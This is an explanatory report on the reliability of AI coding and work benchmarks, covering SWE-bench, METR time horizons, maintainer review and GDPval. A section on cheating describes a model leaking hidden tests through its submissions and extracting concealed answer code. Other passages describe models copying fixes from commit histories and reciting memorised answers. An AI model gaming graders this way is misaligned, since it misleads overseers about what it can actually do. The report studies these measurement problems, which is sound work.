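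To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 rounds, and measured how much they could recite. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited the task's description and fix, including line numbers. This is strong evidence that the models had seen the answers, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

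Leaked answers distort scores most when a benchmark's tests are unfair. A system that solves the pylint problem from scratch will probably fail the tests, while one that remembers the name get_annotation will pass. As models run out of fair tasks to solve, more of each further gain comes from remembered answers. OpenAI concluded that improvements on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development, and it stopped reporting the score. That conclusion applies to the last few points of the score. OpenAI also says that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress early on, when models had yet to solve hundreds of the fair tasks.

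### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that tracks models' scores on the benchmark. CAIS runs every model in the same simple agent software, because developers' own agent software differs and improvements to it could be mistaken for improvements in the model.

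Within eight months the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks among the suspect ones, while software engineers, with five reviewing each of the same tasks, found 249. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes another audit of the whole benchmark, in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks as broken when their tests were too lenient.

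The score of 80.3% is odd, because no honest system could score above 70% if 30% of the tasks rejected every honest solution. The best models must therefore have passed around a third of the broken tasks, or more if they failed any of the sound ones. Lenient tests explain part of this. The engineers thought that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that an incomplete repair could pass. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which store every past change to the code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason.

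Nobody knows whether the benchmark's faults raise or lower the score on balance, so the rise of 57 percentage points is easier to interpret than the final level. The tasks had the same faults at the start, so the faults could produce a rise only if models became better at exploiting them or had seen more of the answers. That probably happened to some extent, but it is unlikely to account for most of the gain.

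OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than a year after making it. It now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch instead of adapting old pull requests. It also notes that better models make faults in benchmarks easier to find, because agents can read the tests, run them and study hundreds of failed attempts, which would once have been too expensive to be practical.

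### Measuring difficulty in human time

Each new benchmark starts a new series of scores, so there is no way to tell whether going from 23% to 80% on SWE-bench Pro is a bigger advance than going from 49% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasting is even harder. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can predict benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2035, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge them do not exist yet.

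*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. This puts a model that can barely write a coherent paragraph on the same scale as one that can write complex programs. The resulting graph became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which called METR's graph the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

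The first step is to time people. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each result. The shortest take seconds. One of the longer ones, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If there are no reliable human times, METR estimates the length.

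These professionals start each task with no background on it, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Somebody who already knew the code might finish it much sooner.

Next, METR has the agent attempt the same tasks, typically six or eight times each. The agent works alone each time until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. A program marks every attempt as pass or fail.

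Finally, METR fits a curve. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR gives the chance that an agent passes a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the task's length in human time. This is the logistic curve from the previous section, with log h as the agent's capability and log t as the task's difficulty. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two is as large a step in difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A program finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks that have many close relatives in the suite get less weight.

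Suppose an agent attempts twelve tasks, three at each of four lengths, and tries each task six times.

| Task length for a person | Passes out of 18 attempts | Pass rate | Odds of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 11% | 1 to 8 |

On METR's curve, the odds of passing a task equal (h/t)^β, where t is the task's length and h is the agent's time horizon. With β = 1 and h = 2 hours, the curve matches every row exactly. For example, it gives odds of 8 to 1 for a 15-minute task. The agent's time horizon is two hours, although none of the twelve tasks takes two hours. Real results scatter around the curve, and METR estimates the uncertainty by refitting the curve to many random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

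The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which this agent reaches on 30-minute tasks. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be much larger in practice. In METR's analysis from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

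The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can keep working. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon may always pass some two-hour tasks and always fail others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

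### How the estimates have changed

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. It also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, scored wrongly or easy to cheat on. The table gives the results, in minutes, for seven models from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*.

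| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on the new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Some horizons moved by more than half, but the seven models stayed in the same order. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, because the older models' horizons shrank while the newer ones' grew. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but this comparison is partly circular, since both versions use the old estimates for the earliest models.

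The larger suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the others. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But METR's estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because a model that passes most of the tasks in the suite leaves few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

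On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR judged the model roughly on trend, relying partly on additional evidence from Anthropic, its developer.

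METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, it found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. METR's older data already showed the horizon doubling faster than the original rate of once every seven months. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days (about 3.6 months) on the first suite of 170 tasks and 89 days on the suite of 228 tasks. At 109 days, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

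### How much depends on the analysis

A time horizon is an estimate from a statistical model, and other reasonable models give different estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, a penalty on steep curves that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. METR then tried other changes, which affect the estimates for the strongest AI models most.

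| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of the strongest models |
|---|---|
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as 8 hours long | 10% to 15% lower |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

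The choice of curve can cause a model's estimated time horizon to fall when its results improve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, so even a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. Removing them lets the curve drop more steeply and cross 50% success at a shorter task length.

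A few tasks can also make a large difference. The 40% drop when the public tasks are removed comes almost entirely from five long machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

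The task lengths are also rough estimates. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR is likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, just as the top scorers in an exam tend to have been a little lucky. This probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

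Errors of this size matter less for the trend. If an error multiplied every horizon by the same amount, the doubling time would not change. If only the newest horizon were wrong, and Opus 4.6's 12 hours should be 30% lower, that would remove about half a doubling from the nearly eight between the first GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6. The doubling time over those years would then be only about 7% longer.

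METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He fitted a spline, a flexible curve built from short pieces, instead of assuming a straight line. Theُ curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI systems than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

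This result casts doubt mainly on METR's trend between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour, in early 2025. The best models crossed the flat region in those two years, so some of the growth probably required less improvement than the graph suggests. The flat region cannot explain the following year, when the longest horizon grew from about one hour to 12, because Fithian's line is close to straight over that range. However, METR also has fewer tasks in that range, and their lengths are less reliable.

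### Cheating on automatic graders

An automatic grader usually checks only the result of an attempt, not how the agent got it. For its own tasks, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that showed the expected answer.

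METR's estimate therefore depended heavily on how it counted these attempts. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), reported a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and 270 hours if it counts as success, with uncertainty ranging from 5 to 11,400 hours.

In the toy example, reclassifying a sixth of the runs can make the horizon more than five times as long. Suppose the agent passed the tests by cheating in 12 of the runs that the table counts as failures, six on the four-hour tasks and six on the 16-hour tasks. If those runs still count as failures, the horizon stays at two hours. If they count as successes, the agent has 16, 12, 12 and 8 passes at the four lengths, and the best-fitting curve crosses 50% at about 10.7 hours.

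The effect is larger for a stronger agent because its curve may not fall to 50% within the range of task lengths tested. No task in the suite METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol was longer than about 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation to tasks about nine times as long as any the model attempted.

Counting cheating as success gives a model credit for work it did not do, but counting it as failure can underrate the model, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR could learn more by closing the loophole and running the task again, although a capable model may find another loophole. METR also believes that how often a model cheats depends partly on how the instructions are worded.

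Cheating also makes automatic scoring depend partly on human judgement. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. They have to judge whether a clever solution broke the rules or was only one that the task's writer did not expect. Cheating that nobody notices still counts as success. As models get better at finding loopholes, evaluators have to put more effort into this review to keep new scores comparable with old ones.

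### The work behind the trend

The coding record shows most reliably which models are better at well-specified software tasks and roughly how fast models are improving at them. The exact level of ability is less certain, and readers misunderstand that figure most easily. METR warns, for example, that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI system can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

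METR's tasks leave out much of what makes a job difficult. Employees draw on earlier conversations and years of familiarity with a project, while METR designs its tasks so that an outsider can do them from the written instructions. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people assess the whole result than when automated tests score it. It has also found that time horizons, which measure the length of tasks agents can complete, have grown in a similar way in other fields but from very different levels.

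Mythos 5 performed much better on scorable tasks than on tasks that need judgement. It did so well on METR's hardest software tasks that METR could not use them to set an upper limit on its ability. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development projects lasting several weeks.

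## The same code graded by tests and by maintainers

A low score on a judged benchmark may reflect harder work or a stricter grader. Comparing it with the score on a scorable benchmark cannot separate these causes, because the two benchmarks usually also differ in subject, task length and the software the agent runs in. An evaluator can isolate the effect of grading by giving the same finished code to two graders, since any difference between the scores then comes from the grading.

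METR has twice compared how hidden tests and human reviewers grade the same code. The reviewers decided whether each change was good enough to merge, or add to the official version of a project's code. In open-source software, this decision is made by maintainers, the programmers responsible for a project. They want a repair that works, but also code that other people can read and modify later.

Suppose an agent submits 100 repairs and 60 pass the tests. Maintainers would merge 35 of those 60, as well as 5 of the 40 that failed. The test score is 60% and the acceptance rate is 40%, a gap of 20 points. The two graders disagree about 30 repairs, but the 5 good repairs that failed the tests offset 5 of the 25 poor ones that passed. An evaluator therefore needs people to review failed attempts too.

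### A small comparison in 2025

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and 3 from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The tasks came from METR's trial of developer productivity, in which people familiar with the projects had taken 20 minutes to four hours per task, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and its code passed the tests from the original human solutions 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

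METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four had passed all the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge. The reviewers looked for five kinds of failure, and one attempt could have several.

| Failure | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
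| Documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors that style-checking programs look for | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code, such as code that is wordy or fragile | 64% | 50% |

In one stdlib-js task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in half. Its function passed all 26 test cases, but the agent had rewritten something the library already contained, added unnecessary checks, and left the documentation, formatting and tests below the project's standard. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

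The four attempts that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original developers took to do a task from scratch. The repair times are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects, but they suggest that the agent had done much of the work, for which it received no credit under pass-or-fail human grading.

Attempts that passed the tests had the last four problems about as often as those that failed, but four attempts are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if maintainers would merge half of all such changes, they would still reject four in a row about one time in 16. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR had not checked how many human-written changes its reviewers would have accepted.

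### Maintainers review the code

METR ran a larger comparison in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 solutions from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models on the benchmark. Of these solutions, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

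The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions without being told which changes came from people. They worked on GitHub, the website where they normally review code, with each project restored to its state before the repair. For each change, they either accepted it or requested revisions, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far it had progressed towards something they would merge.

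METR made some allowances for the models by removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault among passing attempts in the 2025 comparison. The maintainers didn't have the automated checks they would have in real life, but METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests.

METR found no sign that reviewing several solutions to the same problem made the maintainers stricter or more lenient. With the model and the task held constant, the acceptance rate rose by 1.6 percentage points from one round of review to the next, with a standard error of 3.7.

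### Correcting for disagreement between reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human changes, even though all of them had previously been merged into their projects. Most of the rejected changes were probably close to acceptable, since the maintainers judged the human changes to be, on average, 90% of the way to a version they would merge. Many rejections may therefore have reflected personal standards about finishing touches.

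Maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, and it would be unfair to expect models to do better, so METR divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its corrected score is 50%, because they accept its work half as often as human work. The human changes all pass the tests, so test scores need no correction.

This is a special case of the formula that Lee and colleagues use for model graders. It assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good changes (q₁ = 0.68) and reject every bad one (q₀ = 1). The second assumption raises the models' corrected scores. If maintainers also accepted one bad change in ten, a raw score of 34% would become (0.34 − 0.1)/0.58, or about 41%, instead of 50%.

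Reviewers sometimes accept bad changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 met the study's standard for a real improvement, and 9 made no significant difference or made the software slower.

The figure of 68% is also uncertain. With 47 changes, its standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. A raw score of 34% would then correspond to a corrected score between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

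The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, because these were already part of their projects. If that made the maintainers more lenient, 68% is too high and the correction understates how well the models did.

### The size of the gap

After the correction, test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than acceptance rates. The table also shows how much faster test scores rose than acceptance rates. A negative number means that acceptance rates rose faster.

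| Comparison | Gap in percentage points (standard error) | Extra yearly gain in test scores, in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn tasks | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx tasks | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest tasks | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |
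| All five models, without the correction | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |

The corrected and uncorrected gaps together imply that the models passed the tests in about 58% of attempts and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The gap is nine standard errors wide and appears in all three projects, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The correction is also unlikely to have created it. If the true acceptance rate for human changes were anywhere between 55% and 81%, the gap would still be about 16 to 30 points. The gap would disappear only if that rate were about 39%, which is more than four standard errors below the rate METR observed.

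The gap also persists under a more lenient human standard. METR recalculated the scores, counting a change as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes reached roughly this level. The models still scored about half as high as on the tests alone, so fussiness over final details cannot fully explain the gap.

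METR's treatment of failed attempts is more open to doubt. In the main analysis, it assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption against the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid repair. But METR did not choose these changes at random.

Later work found many more valid repairs that the tests reject. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked two AI models to look for overly strict tests like those in OpenAI's audit. Both models flagged the same 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23% of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests for flagged tasks. Aggarwal and Hu regraded 2,186 repairs that had failed the original tests, and 61% now passed. Counting these as successes would raise the scores of the 30 best public submissions by 7 to 12 percentage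 points.

A repair that passes a loosened test may still not be good enough to merge. If maintainers accepted these repairs at the same corrected rate as others that pass the tests, about 58%, acceptance would rise by 4 to 7 points and METR's gap would shrink to between 17 and 20 points. Even that adjustment may be too large, because loosened tests can let bad repairs through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither grader had flagged, 29% of the previously failed repairs passed.

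### Why maintainers rejected changes that passed

The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some did not properly solve the problem, some solved it but broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch many faults of the first two kinds. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 repairs that had previously passed, or about 20%. Stronger tests can also reject good code if they are tied to details of the original solution. The project found this fault in its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks before revising them.

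The mixture of reasons differed between models. For each model, the table gives the number of changes that passed the tests, out of at most 95, and METR's two estimates of the model's 50% time horizon, one calculated from the test results and the other from the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Changes that passed | Horizon according to tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
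| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Maintainers accepted considerably more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed, but the code was too poor to merge. The next Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, mainly improved the quality of the code, and its test result rose by only three passes.

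The tests showed that more of Opus 4's code worked, an improvement that a decision to accept or reject the code could not show. The maintainers found that Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code, which the tests could not measure. Recording the reasons for rejection works like partial credit, because it shows a model moving from serious faults to minor ones before its acceptance rate rises.

The two graders also rated GPT-5 differently. It passed almost as many tests as Sonnet 4.5, but METR found that its code was of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models' code.

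A headline figure such as the time horizon can depend heavily on the grader. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about six times as long when tests graded its code as when maintainers did. The exact lengths are unreliable, because SWE-bench gives only rough ranges for how long its tasks take people, and METR often had to extend its curve beyond the data to find the point of 50% success. These horizons also can't be compared with those on METR's main graph, which come from different tasks.

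### Whether the gap is growing

METR estimates that maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error is 5.5, so the estimate is about 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. If this difference is real, forecasts that extend the test scores will become steadily more misleading.

The estimate also changes a lot with the choice of models and tasks. Leaving out GPT-5, the only model in the study that was not the best available when it was released, reduces the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR considers the evidence for a slower pace weak, and its calculation using time horizons was too noisy to settle the matter.

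METR's data can establish the size of the gap but not its trend. Every reviewed change contributes to the average gap, but a trend depends on differences between models, and METR had only five. Four of them were released within about seven months in 2025, so the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024, has a large influence on the slope. Reviewing more code from the same five models would make each acceptance rate more precise, but it would not show whether those models were typical of their time.

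Measuring pace in percentage points can also be misleading. Suppose maintainers always accept 58% of the changes that pass the tests. If the test score rises 20 points, from 40% to 60%, acceptance rises only 12 points, from 23% to 35%. The gap between the test score and acceptance widens even though the changes that pass are no better or worse.

METR's figures are close to this pattern. The corrected and uncorrected trends together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and corrected acceptance by about 18. If maintainers had consistently accepted 58% of passing changes, acceptance would have risen by about 16 points a year. The slower rise in acceptance is therefore no evidence that models were learning to satisfy the tests at the expense of quality.

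The Entropic Thoughts post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further, concluding from the acceptance rates that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It predicted each of the five results from the other four, and a flat line had a smaller average squared error (0.0100) than a rising one (0.0129).

Five results are too few to support that conclusion. A sloping line fitted to four noisy points can predict the fifth badly, so a flat line may predict better even if models are improving. Recording acceptance as yes or no also hides the change in METR's reasons for rejection, from code that did not work to code that worked but was poorly written. The calculation does show that acceptance rates alone are weak evidence of how fast models are improving.

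### A single attempt, without feedback

METR does not interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. METR also used only one kind of agent software, and the maintainers were reviewing code for problems that their projects had solved long before.

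Agents can do better in ordinary use. Microsoft reported in March 2026 that its engineers had merged 535 of the 878 changes (61%) that a coding agent had proposed over ten months for dotnet/runtime, a core part of its .NET programming platform. This rate is not comparable with METR's acceptance rates, because the tasks were different and engineers working with an agent can ask it for corrections.

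Real merge decisions also depend on more than the quality of the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 changes proposed by agents and concluded that the outcomes reflect both the agent's ability and how each project handles proposals. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merge rates for such changes fluctuated without a steady trend. People may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which could keep merge rates from rising. METR avoided this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

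### Evidence from newer models

The newest model in METR's comparison is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR's list of *Notes*, which runs to 16 November 2026, includes no repeat of the comparison with later models, and nobody appears to have published one elsewhere. The size of the gap for current models is therefore unknown.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It compares Claude Sonnet 4 with the later Claude Opus 4.6, and an older DeepSeek model with a newer one, on another selection of SWE-bench tasks. The newer models solved more tasks. But on tasks that both models in a pair solved, automated checks for security flaws and hard-to-maintain code found no consistent improvement. These checks don't cover everything a maintainer cares about, so the newer models' patches could still be better in ways that people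 would notice.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe FrontierCode, the closest test of mergeable code with 2026 models, in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They work at Cognition, which makes a coding agent. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 new tasks based on projects they maintain, and specified what they would require before merging a solution. Unit tests, other automatic checks and model graders then apply these requirements to each attempt. An attempt that breaks an essential requirement scores zero, and other attempts receive partial credit for quality.

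One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it to replace the existing warning code throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest, which the maintainer's requirements forbid. The program still printed the right text, so a test of its output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another.

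Opus 4.8 had the highest scores in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The benchmark therefore had room to measure further progress. These scores cannot be used to update METR's gap, because the tasks are new and deliberately difficult, and Lu and colleagues did not report how the same attempts would have scored on ordinary tests alone.

FrontierCode doesn't need maintainers to review every new model's code, as METR's method does. Maintainers do most of their work once, when they write the requirements, and Cognition can then grade later models without them. However, each task takes more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time, and the grading relies partly on models. Scores are also comparable only while the benchmark stays the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has already moved to version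 2.0, which Epoch AI lists as a separate benchmark.

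## Professional work graded against human deliverables

In METR's study, maintainers judged each change by their own standard for acceptable code, and METR corrected for their strictness afterwards. Evaluators of other professional work often build that correction into the test. They give graders two finished versions of the same job, one by an AI system and one by a professional, and ask which is better, so a grader's strictness applies equally to both.

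### Turning comparisons into a score

Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of sales forecasts. They prefer the AI's version in 30 pairs and the professional's in 50, and call the other 20 ties. The AI scores 30% if only wins count, 40% if a tie counts as half a win, and 50% if a tie counts as a win.

Two large benchmarks, OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, count ties as successes in their main scores, so 50% is a lenient definition of parity. If two equally good professionals tied in 20 of 100 comparisons, each would win 40 of the other 80 and score 60%. An AI that scored 50% with the same number of ties would have won 30 comparisons and lost 50.

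### How GDPval chose and graded its tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. These are the occupations with the largest total pay in each sector, among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task about five times. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and bases its scores on them. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

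SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, objects to choosing tasks by share of GDP. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields, and that a benchmark for the strongest models should concentrate there too. GDPx's 206 tasks cover fields including chip design, cybersecurity and law, but not government or real estate. GDPval's broader sample is more useful for estimating how much ordinary office work AI can do.

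To grade a GDPval task, an expert in the relevant occupation reads the request and its reference files, then ranks the deliverables without being told who made them. Each model attempts each task three times, and three experts grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts could sometimes guess which deliverables were the AI's from clues such as the many em dashes in the OpenAI models' work and Grok's occasional mentions of its own name.

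Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and each expert independently misses it equally often, 71% agreement implies that each expert is wrong about 17.6% of the time, since 0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71. This error rate is close to the 20% in the earlier example of a grader that reversed some of its verdicts, and it shrinks the measured differences between models to about 65% of their true size.

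OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Under the same assumptions, this grader is wrong about a quarter of the time and makes differences between models look about half their true size. An evaluator would need about 1.7 times as many comparisons as with expert graders to make up for this. The automated grader also agreed with experts less often when grading OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for experts.

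### From launch to parity

OpenAI ran the original comparisons, including those of its competitors' models. The win rates of its own models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest and won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. In February 2026, about four months after the paper, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals and that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them.

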